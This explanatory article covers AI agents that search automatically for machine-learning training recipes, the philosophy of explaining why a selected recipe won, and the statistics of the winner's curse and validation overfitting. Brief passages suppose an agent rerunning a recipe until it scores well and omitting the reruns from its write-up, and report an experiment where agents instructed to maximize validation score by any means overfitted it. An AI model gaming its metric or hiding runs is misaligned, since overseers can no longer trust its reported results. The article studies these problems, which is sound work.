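# Human understanding of why an automatically selected training recipe won

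## How AI agents search for a training recipe and pick a winner

In automated recipe search, AI agents, instead of people, decide which machine-learning experiments to run. An agent changes part of the procedure, or recipe, for training a model, trains the model, and keeps the change if the model's score improves. The search repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, and the recipe with the best score wins. People may have had no reason to expect that recipe to win. They can try to work out why it won from further experiments, the search records or the agent's own account, and they disagree about how much it matters if they fail.

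Agents now do a large share of the research work at leading AI companies. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents, working without human help, finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) that the estimates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

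### Recipes, runs and scores

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step until the model does its task better. A training recipe is everything that someone has to decide before training starts, including the data, the objective (what counts as an error), the model's architecture, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments), the schedule (how the size of the adjustments changes during training), and the code that implements all of this. A run is one execution of a recipe. It saves copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, and one or more of them are scored at the end.

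Two runs of the same recipe rarely produce the same model, because the starting weights and the order of the data usually depend on random numbers, which are determined by a number called the seed. Changing the seed changes the score a little even when the recipe stays the same, which matters a good deal when a search picks the best of many scores.

Researchers score a model on data it did not see in training. They compare recipes on validation data, and a search often uses the validation score as its selection metric, the number it uses to decide which recipes to keep. A held-out test is stricter because it uses data or tasks that played no part in choosing the winner. The term "held-out" is sometimes also used for data that is new to the model but did influence the choice of recipe. In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained small models from scratch on records of coding agents at work, and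 compared architectures and training methods by a score on 495 recorded sessions that were absent from the training data. Chai calls these sessions held-out, but they guided every round of the research, so by the stricter definition they are validation data. The later test used 91 real software engineering tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A model with 22.8 million weights, not counting its vocabulary tables, solved 3 of them, and one with 905 million solved 34.

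### The search loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and a former director of AI at Tesla, released autoresearch, a small open-source project that lets a coding agent improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. The repository has three main files. The agent must not change `prepare.py`, which prepares the data and contains the evaluation. It may change anything in `train.py`, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. The human edits only `program.md`, which gives the agent its instructions in ordinary English.

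One turn of the loop goes as follows.

1. The agent reads the training code and proposes a change, perhaps a different batch size or a new kind of layer.
2. It edits `train.py` to make the change.
3. It starts a run. Every run lasts five minutes by the clock, not counting start-up and compilation.
4. The evaluation code computes the validation score of the resulting model.
5. If the score beats the best so far, the agent commits the new code to the project's version history. If not, it restores the old code.
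6. The agent begins again from whichever version now stands as the best.

The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text that is new to it. Models read text in chunks called tokens. If the validation text is B bytes long, then

bits per byte = (1/B) × Σ −log₂ p(token | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all tokens in the text. A model that gives high probabilities to the right tokens gets a low score, and lower is better. Dividing by bytes, and not by tokens, keeps the comparison fair when a change to the recipe alters the vocabulary of tokens. The fixed time limit has a similar purpose, since it puts a large slow model and a small fast one under the same constraint. It also means that a change can win just by making the code faster, because faster code fits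 more training into five minutes.

The search decides whether to keep a change based only on two measured scores, s(r′) for the recipe r′ that the agent proposes and s(r*) for the best recipe so far, r*. It replaces r* with r′ if s(r′) < s(r*), and otherwise keeps r*.

Each run takes five minutes, so the loop gets through about 12 experiments an hour and roughly 100 in a night, according to the website Garry's List. The site also lists the changes from one session in which the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15. No one has to be present, because the agent has instructions not to stop and ask the human whether to continue, according to a guide by the software vendor Verdent. In a two-day run described by Fortune (2026), the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. This speedup is better evidence than the scores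 from the search itself, because it shows that the changes also work on a model the agent hadn't tuned.

Critics quoted by Fortune called autoresearch a rediscovery of AutoML, an older family of methods for automatic tuning. The loop of measuring and selecting is old, but the search can now try a wider range of changes. Earlier methods usually picked from a fixed space of settings or architectures, so a person had written down the options beforehand and presumably had some reason to include them. An agent that can edit the code freely can arrive at a change that nobody had listed.

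### A search of 1,197 trials

Karpathy's project is deliberately small, with one agent, one file and one processor. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, a May 2026 paper by Ning, Li and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University, describes the same kind of loop run with teams of agents on three tasks. People chose the starting recipes, the files open to editing, the metrics, the prompts and the division of labour. Once the search had begun, they did not choose proposals, edit recipes, override scores or repair failed trials.

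All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but each had a speciality, such as architecture, optimization or data. An agent read a digest of earlier trials, edited the recipe and submitted it with a one-sentence hypothesis and a numerical estimate of the improvement. A separate program, which the recipe could not alter, then measured the result. A trial counted as a "keep" only if it followed the task's rules and scored strictly better than the best so far.

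The tasks differ mainly in their constraints. In Parameter Golf, a language model and its code must together fit into 16 megabytes, and training may take at most ten minutes on eight H100 processors. NanoChat-D12 allows 90 minutes to train a language model, which is then scored on the CORE benchmark. The goal of CIFAR-10 Airbench96 is to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy, averaged over several seeds, as fast as possible.

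| Task | Selection metric | Start | Winner | Change | Trials | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Validation bits per byte (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12 | CORE (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% | 200 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Training time in seconds (lower is better) | 26.3560 | 25.1464 | −4.59% | 97 | 4 |

The search chose its winners by these scores, which do not come from a separate held-out test. The baselines also differ in how they were obtained. The CIFAR baseline combines runs under ten seeds, the NanoChat baseline comes from a single run, and the Parameter Golf baseline is the published record, which Ning and colleagues did not remeasure on their own machines.

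A person can trace how the agents achieved the large gain on NanoChat. An agent specializing in systems noticed that some of the model's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, were using a slow software path. Moving all twelve layers to a faster path raised CORE from 0.1618 to 0.1695. Later agents used the time saved to train on more data, which raised the score to 0.2029 and then, after further increases in data, to 0.2241. The last change kept, a small learnable adjustment to the model's output, brought it to 0.2244. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on more text in the same 90 minutes. The slow path was slow on that particular hardware, so a laboratory with other machines might not save any time by making the same change. Without repeated runs, the final gain of 0.0003 is weak evidence that the output adjustment helped.

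On CIFAR, 81 of the 97 trials fell short of the accuracy requirement. One of these was fast, finishing in 25.1650 seconds, but reached only 95.956% accuracy. A later trial kept its settings but shortened the warm-up, the opening stretch in which the learning rate climbs to its peak, from 10% of the run to 5%. That recipe took 25.1464 seconds and won with an accuracy of 96.008%, less than a hundredth of a percentage point above the requirement.

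Agents found far more improvements when they could build on a shared record of earlier trials. Ning and colleagues repeated the Parameter Golf search without this record, giving the agents only the current best code, its score and the background notes fixed before launch. In 200 trials these agents found 3 improvements, compared with 16 for agents with the record, and they found none in their last 125 trials. The winning recipe from such a search therefore combines many changes, each tested only in combination with the changes before it.

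The agents mostly combined and adapted known techniques. Ning and colleagues report nothing as new as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was in its time. This should make the winning recipes easier to understand, since a person can look up why a familiar technique usually helps, but the technique may have helped a particular recipe for a different reason.

### Reasons before and after the result

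Traditionally, a researcher starts with a reason and then runs an experiment to test it. Suppose she suspects that her model wastes the early part of training because the learning rate climbs too slowly. She can predict that a shorter warm-up should help, and that it should help more in short runs than in long ones. A reason like this, stated so that another person can check it, is a rationale. She tests it with a handful of runs, and if they fail, that counts against both her idea and her recipe. If the recipe wins, she already has a candidate explanation, and the pattern across short and long runs gives her some evidence for it beyond the winning score.

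An automated search keeps recipes based on their scores, and an explanation can come later or not at all. But much tuning by hand is also trial and error. Karpathy, who did it for well over a decade, describes a similar cycle of having an idea, implementing it and checking whether the loss went down. Agents also sometimes give reasons for what they try, such as the hypotheses in Ning and colleagues' trials.

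But those hypotheses did not affect which recipes the search kept, and they were a poor guide to which ones it would keep. Of the 1,197 trials, 560 broke a rule of the task or failed for technical reasons. Of the 637 that produced a valid score, 45 (about 7%) beat the best score so far, though this became harder with each success. The agents also had a hypothesis for each of the failures. A researcher's single correct prediction is some evidence for her reasoning, but a hypothesis attached to one of the 45 successful recipes is weaker evidence, because the search would have kept the same recipe with a different hypothesis or none.

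### A standing example

Real searches can be much larger than this one. In a project by the company Prime Intellect, agents did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours on H200 processors, and cut the number of steps a model needs to reach a set validation loss from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930. An invented search over 1,000 recipes, with round numbers, is still a convenient running example.

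Suppose an agent selects training recipes by their benchmark score out of 100. The starting recipe, or baseline, averages 50.0 points. Scores for any one recipe vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so about two in three runs land within 0.3 points of that recipe's average. The agent produces 1,000 candidate recipes and runs each once. The best score is 52.0, and the recipe that achieved it differs from the baseline in two places, change A and change B.

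Nobody predicted the 2.0-point gain. It may come from A, B or their combination, and part of it may come from a lucky seed or a fault in the benchmark. The score of 52.0 is consistent with all of these explanations.

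## What it means to know why a recipe won

"Why did it win?" can mean at least five different questions, and a person may be able to answer one fully and the others not at all. In the invented search over 1,000 recipes, the baseline scored 50.0 and the winner, which differed from it by changes A and B, scored 52.0. For this search, the five questions are as follows.

1. Why did the search keep this recipe? Its score was the highest of the 1,000. That answer is complete, and anyone with the list of scores can give it.
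2. Why did it outscore its rivals? It may be a better recipe or it may have had a luckier seed, and which is more likely depends on the rival. Suppose the runner-up scored 51.8. Single runs of two equally good recipes differ with a standard deviation of about 0.42 points (0.3 × √2), so luck could easily produce a gap of 0.2. It is a much poorer explanation for the whole 2.0-point lead over the baseline. If new seeds put the winner's average at 51.5, then luck supplied about 0.5 points of that lead and the recipe 1.5.
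3. Which component made the difference? Someone has to run the baseline with A alone and with B alone. If A alone also averages 51.5 and B alone averages 50.0, the gain comes from A.
4. By what mechanism did A raise the score? A might make the code faster, so that the model trains on more text in the time allowed, or it might make each training step more effective. Giving both versions the same number of steps would help to separate these, because any gain that remains cannot come from the extra steps.
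5. Under what conditions will the gain hold? If it comes from faster code, it may vanish on other hardware. More runs of the original setup will not reveal what happens with different data or a model ten times the size.

Different experiments answer these questions, so we can answer them in any order. Nobody needed a theory to learn that the improvements Karpathy's agent found also worked on a larger model. An engineer may understand exactly how A speeds up the code and still not know whether the winner beat the runner-up by luck. Similarly, a randomized trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out.

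### What selection explains

The answer to the first question is easy to mistake for an answer to the others. The philosopher Elliott Sober explained the difference in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with the example of a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. All the children in the room can read because the school turned away those who couldn't. But the admission rule doesn't explain why any particular child can read. That explanation involves the child's parents and teachers, and the child would have been able to read even without the rule.

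Sober thought that natural selection has the same limit. As *What Selection Can and Cannot Explain* (2022) summarizes his view, selection explains only the make-up of the population, not why an individual organism has the traits it does rather than different ones.

A recipe search works much like the admission rule. It explains why the recipes it selects have high scores, since it discards the others, but not why this recipe averages 51.5 rather than 50.0. The recipe would have the same average if a person had typed it in without a search.

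Philosophers still dispute Sober's claim about organisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, some of his opponents argue that an organism could not have had different parents and still been the same organism. Selection affects which parents reproduce, so on this view it helps explain why individuals have their traits. This argument does not carry over well to recipes, because the same code and data make the same recipe whoever wrote them. In *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, Birch (2012) instead objects to the counterfactual test that Sober's side uses to decide what is relevant to an explanation. Under a test Birch considers better, selection can be relevant to individual traits.

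A third position matters more for recipe search. Razeto-Barry and Frick, whose work the encyclopedia entry describes, grant that selection cannot explain a trait that arises from a single mutation. They argue that it can explain a sequence of changes that would otherwise be very improbable, because selection spreads each change before the next one appears. Many recipe searches build up changes in this way. Selection then explains how fifteen useful changes ended up in one file when no agent would have been likely to propose them all at once. An admission rule cannot explain that. But selection still does not explain why the combination scores well.

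Sober also distinguished selection *for* a trait, which requires that the trait cause the success, from selection *of* a trait, which does not. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) defends evolutionary theory against an argument that relies on the notion of selection for. His best-known illustration is a toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes. If all the small balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. Biologists say that a trait like the green colour hitchhikes. In the running example, B hitchhikes on A, but we cannot tell this from the score because the search scored only the whole recipe.

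### Explanation as knowing what would change

Sober's distinctions show what the search record leaves out, and James Woodward's account of explanation shows what would supply it. On this account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. An intervention is a manipulation that can affect E only through C. If an agent added A and fixed a bug in the same edit, undoing the edit would not be an intervention on A, since the score could fall because the bug came back.

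Explaining an outcome, then, means being able to answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal explanation, which he co-wrote, uses the old example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain why, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. A research agent that credits B for the winner's score makes the same mistake as someone who credits the pills.

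Let f(a, b, c) be a recipe's average score over seeds, where a is 1 if the recipe includes change A and 0 if not, b is defined the same way for change B, and c stands for everything else, including model size, data and hardware. Knowing which component made the difference means knowing how f varies with a and b while c stays fixed. In the example, f(1, 0, c) = f(1, 1, c) = 51.5 and f(0, 1, c) = f(0, 0, c) = 50.0. Knowing where the gain will hold means knowing for which values of c the difference f(1, 1, c) − f(0, 0, c) is clearly above zero.

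Woodward (1997) calls a relationship invariant if it stays the same while other things change, and invariance comes in degrees. The force a spring exerts is proportional to how far it is stretched, but only up to a point, because a spring stretched too far breaks. The rule is still a good causal explanation within its range. "A adds 1.5 points" may be a rule of this kind, correct for the model the agent tested it on but wrong for a much larger one.

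Explanations can also be deeper or shallower. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling body near the ground. Newton's law of gravitation is deeper, because we can also use it to work out how the speed would differ if the Earth had a different mass or the body started far above it. Similarly, someone who knows that A works by letting the model train on 20% more text can predict that A will not help when text is scarce and time is plentiful, whereas someone who knows only the 1.5 points would have to run the experiment to find out.

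Woodward does not count every kind of generality as depth. On his account, learning that a rule about one animal's neural circuit also applies to many other species reveals nothing more about what the original circuit's behaviour depends on. By the same reasoning, if a recipe wins on ten more models, its users have good practical grounds to expect it to win on an eleventh, but they may understand the original win no better than before.

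The philosopher Carl Craver thinks an explanation needs a lot of detail about the mechanism. He regards even the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse as only a sketch, because it did not specify how the channels in the cell membrane open and close at the molecular level. Critics reply that detail can make an explanation less useful. "Smoking causes lung cancer" covers nearly all the relevant cases, while any single carcinogen in the smoke accounts for only some of them, and health campaigns target smoking. For recipes, how much detail is needed depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to delete useless code needs to know only that B does nothing, but if she wants to move the recipe to new hardware without testing it again, she needs to know how A works.

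### How often people had a reason

If automated search means that people no longer know why their recipes work, they must have known before. The record of human research is mixed on whether they did.

The gated linear unit is now a standard part of open language models. An ordinary feed-forward layer in a Transformer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function φ, and multiplies by a second matrix. The gated version computes two products from the same input and multiplies them together, element by element:

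ordinary: φ(xW)W₂

gated: (φ(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several choices of φ. The gated layer has three matrices instead of the usual two, so he cut its width from 3,072 units to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and computation equal. He trained four models of each kind for 65,536 steps to measure how much the results varied between runs, and one of each kind for eight times as long. He scored the models by their log-perplexity on text held back from training, where lower is better.

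| Layer | Short runs (standard deviation) | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with ReLU (baseline) | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 |
| Gated, with sigmoid (the original unit) | 1.982 (0.006) | 1.663 |
| Gated, with no nonlinear function | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 |
| Gated, with GELU | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 |
| Gated, with Swish | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 |

The results table in "GLU Variants Improve Transformer" provides good evidence about why the gated layers outscored their rivals. The best one beat the baseline by 0.055, about eleven times the baseline's standard deviation between runs, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. A gate without any nonlinear function achieves 0.037 of that gain, so multiplying the two matrix products together accounts for about two-thirds of it. Shazeer did not explain the mechanism, writing that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

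Model builders adopted the layer anyway, and a detailed theory of it appeared six years later. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, asked whether gating helps a model fit its training data faster or helps it do better on new data once it has fitted the old. They studied the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records, for each pair of training examples, how much a training step on one example also changes the output for the other. Its condition number κ is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. A high κ means that training corrects some patterns of error much more slowly than others. In the worst case the training loss after t steps obeys

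loss after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × initial loss,

so the number of steps needed grows roughly in proportion to κ. For n examples with d input dimensions, Lyu and colleagues showed that κ grows as n/d in an ordinary two-layer network and as n/d² in a gated one. Gating should therefore speed up training. In experiments that included GPT-2, gated and ordinary models with the same training loss had about the same gap between training and test loss, which also suggests that the benefit is speed. The proof assumes two layers and random Gaussian inputs, so it is a simplified account of what happens in a large Transformer. Still, it answers a what-if question that Shazeer's table leaves open. The loss curves of the two kinds of network can cross during training, so which is ahead may depend on when training stops.

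People had no explanation for why gated units worked, but they had one for batch normalization that was probably wrong. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015. It adds layers that control the mean and variance of the values passing through a network. They argued that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as the earlier layers learn. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found no link between the performance gain and a reduction in this shift. When the researchers brought the shift back by adding random noise after the normalization layers, the networks trained about as well as before. They proposed instead that normalization makes the loss landscape smoother, so that small changes to the weights have more predictable effects. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch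 Normalization*, from the same month, offered another explanation, that the technique lets training adjust the length and direction of the weights separately. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that the original rationale seems invalid, but adds that researchers publish "thousands of similarly vague claims" every year.

Human researchers have also often failed to establish which component was responsible for an improvement. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that too many papers propose several tweaks without the ablations that would separate their effects, when sometimes a single tweak produced all of the improvement. They partly blamed peer reviewers for favoring technical novelty, although progress often comes from more routine work such as tuning settings or cleaning data. They also acknowledged that many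 papers include good ablations.

So people often didn't understand why their recipes won even before automated search. A defender of the older practice can reply that even a wrong explanation was useful, because other people could test it. If batch normalization works by reducing covariate shift, then putting the shift back should remove the benefit. Santurkar and colleagues put it back and the benefit stayed, which was evidence against that explanation. Shazeer's joke, however, offered no explanation to test.

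This reply seems right, with two qualifications. A rationale has to be clear before anyone can test it, and "internal covariate shift" was unclear enough that *Dive into Deep Learning* had to guess at its meaning. Research agents can also write down predictions, as they did in Ning and colleagues' search. But critics' attention has become scarcer. Batch normalization was a single famous technique with a single famous rationale, and a strong test still took three years to appear. A search that produces 1,197 hypotheses in one project gives critics far more to check and less reason to care about any one of them.

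### Explaining a winner afterwards

People can also work out an explanation after a search has picked its winner, but they risk accepting one merely because it is plausible. A clever person can tell a plausible story about almost any recipe. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that their colleagues accepted "just so" stories about how traits evolved for no better reason. The optimizer Lion shows that an explanation after the fact can be more than plausible.

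*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes how a program search at Google found the optimizer Lion. The search generated candidate optimizers and scored them on proxy tasks, which took less compute than the large training runs they stood in for. Success on a proxy was a poor guide to success on the large runs, so the researchers needed extra techniques to deal with the gap, and they tested Lion on a range of architectures, datasets and tasks. These tests gave them evidence about where Lion's advantage holds before anyone had a theory of how it works.

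The algorithm itself is short. At each step, for each weight θ with gradient g, Lion computes

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

θ ← θ − η(sign(c) + λθ)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here m is a running average of past gradients, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade, η is the learning rate, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Lion mixes the current gradient with past ones and keeps only the sign of the result. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) notes that Lion uses less memory than the optimizer Adam, which also stores a running average of squared gradients.

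Such a rule moves the weight by the same amount whether the gradient is tiny or huge, so it is not obvious that it minimizes anything. Theorists took up this problem after the search. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025), which follows an earlier analysis, covers a family of optimizers that includes Lion. It constructs a quantity from the objective and some terms that involve the weights and m, and proves that the optimizer minimizes this quantity in the limit of small steps, though the objective itself may rise for a while during training.

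For Lion, those terms imply a limit on the size of every weight, which also follows from the update rule. The sign term moves a weight by at most η, while the decay term shrinks it by ηλ|θ|. Once |θ| exceeds 1/λ, the decay term is larger than any possible sign term, so the weight shrinks. Lion therefore minimizes the loss while keeping the size of every weight within 1/λ. This is an explanation in Woodward's sense because we can use it to predict the effect of a change nobody has made yet, for instance that doubling the weight decay λ would halve the limit.

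The theory explains what Lion minimizes, but not why Lion matches or beats Adam on many large models. Lion was also unusually easy to analyze because it is a three-line rule that does one job. The winner of the Parameter Golf search came out of 36 successive improvements to a whole training recipe, so a theorist would first have to find out which of them matter.

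## Winning by chance among many runs

The winning score in a search usually overstates how good its recipe is. If someone picks a recipe in advance and runs it once, the score is about as likely to be too high as too low. But the best of 1,000 scores tends to be too high, because lucky runs are more likely than unlucky ones to come out on top. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, or the optimizer's curse, and it happens even when nobody makes a mistake or cheats. Anyone trying to explain the winner's 2.0-point gain in the running example may therefore be looking for reasons behind a gain that is partly or entirely luck.

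### The best of many equal recipes

Suppose all 1,000 recipes in the example are equally good. Each has a true average of 50.0, and each score is 50.0 plus random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.3. How high will the best score be?

A rough answer follows from how quickly the tail of the bell curve thins out. The chance that a single score lies more than x standard deviations above average is roughly e^(−x²/2). Among n scores, about n × e^(−x²/2) lie that far out, and this number falls to one when x = √(2 ln n). So

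expected best score ≈ average + σ√(2 ln n).

The rough formula overshoots, because the true tail is thinner than e^(−x²/2). Ma and Tian (2025) use a standard correction, which subtracts (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n)) from the square root. For 1,000 recipes this lowers the multiplier from 3.72 to 3.12, slightly below the exact value of 3.24. No simple formula gives the exact values, as the writer Gwern notes, but a computer can get them from an integral in Cook (2022), *Order statistics for normal distributions*:

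exact multiplier = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from it falls below x.

| Equal recipes | Rough multiplier | Exact multiplier | Best score above average, if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

The winner of a search over 1,000 identical recipes would therefore score about 50.97, and a reader who saw only that score might credit the recipe with almost a full point of improvement. Doubling the noise would double this overstatement, whereas going from 100 recipes to 1,000 adds only 0.22 points. The count n should include every run that could have won, but a reader may not know how many there were if an agent reran a recipe until it scored well and left the reruns out of its write-up.

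The winner in the example scored 52.0, which luck alone cannot plausibly explain. That score is 6.7 standard deviations above 50.0. If the noise follows a bell curve, the chance that even one of 1,000 equally good recipes would reach it is less than one in ten million, so some of the recipes must be better than others.

### When some recipes really are better

Let q be a recipe's true average and e the noise in its one run, so its score is y = q + e. Suppose q follows a bell curve across the 1,000 recipes, centred on 50.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Since q and e are independent, their variances add, and the variance of the scores is 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34.

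The best prediction of q from y is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of q and y divided by the variance of y. The noise is unrelated to q, so the covariance is just the variance of q, which is 0.25. The slope is the shrinkage factor:

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.735

expected true average = 50.0 + 0.735 × (52.0 − 50.0) = 51.47

About 1.5 of the winner's 2.0 points should therefore remain on fresh seeds. The true average would be within 0.26 points of this estimate about two times in three.

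The number of recipes does not appear in the shrinkage factor. A larger search makes a score of 52.0 more likely to turn up. But once a recipe has that score, the other 999 scores provide no further information about it, as long as we already know how much quality and noise vary. If we don't know how much quality varies, we can estimate it by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of all the scores (0.34 − 0.09). Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a version of this method for language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. They also give a formula for the expected overstatement before anyone has seen the scores. With independent noise it is

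(1 − shrinkage factor) × standard deviation of the scores × exact multiplier,

which in the example is 0.265 × 0.583 × 3.24 = 0.50 points.

The calculation assumes that quality and noise follow bell curves, that every recipe is equally noisy, that the runs are independent, and that the average candidate is as good as the baseline. The last assumption is doubtful because in Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. If the average candidate in the example scored 49.0, the winner's expected average would be 49.0 + 0.735 × 3.0 = 51.2, so only 1.2 points of the gain would be real.

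The result also depends heavily on how much the recipes differ. Suppose earlier searches have found the large improvements, and the quality of the remaining candidates has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The shrinkage factor is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, so on average nine-tenths of an apparent gain is luck. A small improvement to a heavily tuned recipe therefore deserves much more suspicion than the same improvement to a crude one.

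Choosing by noisy scores still works fairly well. In a typical search with the original numbers, the winner would score 51.89 and have a true average of 51.39, while the best recipe among the 1,000 would average 51.62. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, distinguishes the gap between the winning estimate and the winner's own average (0.50 points in this example) from the gap between that estimate and the average of the truly best option (0.27). We need the winner's own average to explain its success.

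When a search builds each recipe on the last one kept, noise can also make it reject real improvements. Suppose the current best recipe has a recorded score of 52.0 but a true average of 51.5, and an agent proposes a change that would raise the average to 51.8. A single run of the improved recipe beats 52.0 only about one time in four, so the search will probably reject the change. If it ran both recipes afresh, the better one would win about three times in four. Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in". Their results are consistent with it, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

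Harmful changes can also be accepted. If a change makes a recipe worse by one standard deviation of the noise in the comparison, it still looks like an improvement 16% of the time. When it does, its measured effect is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. A winner built from dozens of accepted changes may well include some that hurt it.

### Lucky seeds, checkpoints and validation data

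Besides a lucky seed, a search can pick a lucky checkpoint or adapt to a particular validation set. Rerunning the recipe with new seeds does not necessarily reveal the last two problems.

A lucky seed can produce a model that is better than others trained with the same recipe and stays better on new data, but the recipe will not reproduce that advantage with other seeds. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, worried about this after making a series of changes to a small language model, the best of which improved the result by only 2%. Thomas trained seven more models to measure the noise and found that the random initial weights made a considerable difference, while other randomness during training made little. The blogger adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, reports that some gains from one session of Karpathy's autoresearch did not replicate in the next, and quotes Karpathy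 as saying, "These things are fragile."

Scores also fluctuate within a single run. The research institute Ai2 measures this noise as the standard deviation of a benchmark score over a run's final checkpoints, using the last 30 for its model OLMo 2 7B. If 30 such scores varied independently, the best would be about two standard deviations above their average. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so the actual gap is probably smaller. Picking the best checkpoint therefore inflates a run's score. New seeds will not reveal this if researchers pick each run's best checkpoint on the same validation data, because every score is inflated by a similar amount. They can avoid this by always using the last checkpoint, or by scoring the chosen one on fresh data.

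Overfitting a validation set can be much worse, because an agent can use each score to decide what to try next. Suppose a validation set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so no model can average more than 50% on new questions. An agent submits 1,000 random guessers, and the best scores about 55%. The agent then uses the other scores too, by reversing every guesser that scored below 50% and having all 1,000 vote on each question. Each guesser is now right on only slightly more than half of the validation questions, but the majority vote is right on about 79% of them, while still being right on only 50% of new questions.

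The danger depends on how much information about the validation set can reach the final model. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state a theorem that they credit to work by Dwork and colleagues in 2015. Suppose the validation data can affect the final model only through one of M possible messages, with the list of messages fixed in advance. For a validation set of n examples and an error measure between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

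|validation error − true error| ≤ √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)).

A thousand precise scores can form an enormous number of different combinations, so the guarantee becomes very weak. In 2015, Blum and Hardt proposed a remedy called the Ladder, which releases a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the best so far. Bertran and colleagues revealed even less, telling the agent only whether each submission had improved on the best.

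With 50 submissions, the first always counts as an improvement, and the next six can come at any of the 49 remaining positions, so there are about 14 million possible patterns by the seventh improvement. The error bound depends only on the logarithm of that number. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence overall, the measured error is within 2.4 percentage points of the true error at the first improvement and within 4.7 points at the seventh.

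### How much agents overfit in practice

These guarantees cover the worst case, and research agents do not usually behave like the coin-flip guesser. Bertran and colleagues ran agents based on Claude Opus on eight datasets, with tasks ranging from classifying census records to training language models. The agents received ordinary numerical scores, in some cases for several hundred iterations, and their results on hidden holdout data stayed close to their validation results throughout. Agents told only whether each model was an improvement did about as well on the holdout data or slightly better.

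To test whether the winning recipes depended on details of the validation data, Bertran and colleagues had an agent summarize each one in at most 32 tokens. That is enough to name an optimizer and a batch size, but not to record the answers to thousands of validation examples. A fresh agent then rebuilt the recipe from the summary and the training data, without seeing the validation data or the original code. Of 41 rebuilt models, 38 matched, beat, or came within 5% of the original's validation result.

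The agents overfitted when Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. In all 38 cases, fresh agents, now given summaries of up to 128 tokens, failed to reproduce the validation result. They also failed in 6 of the other 64 cases, so a failed reproduction is a good warning sign of overfitting but not proof.

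Hu and Tang found much larger gaps, probably in part because they used far smaller validation sets. In their main study, the final score on the questions used for selection was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on new questions when there were 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 validation examples for most of their tasks. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error of measured accuracy is 10 percentage points with 16 questions, 2.5 with 256 and less than 0.6 with 5,000.

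GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, had the same problem. When it was tested on classifying banking queries with 16 validation questions, its validation scores implied an improvement of 18.8 points, but the real improvement was 1.2. These experiments changed a model's instructions without retraining it, so the exact numbers may not apply to training recipes, but the statistics of selection are the same.

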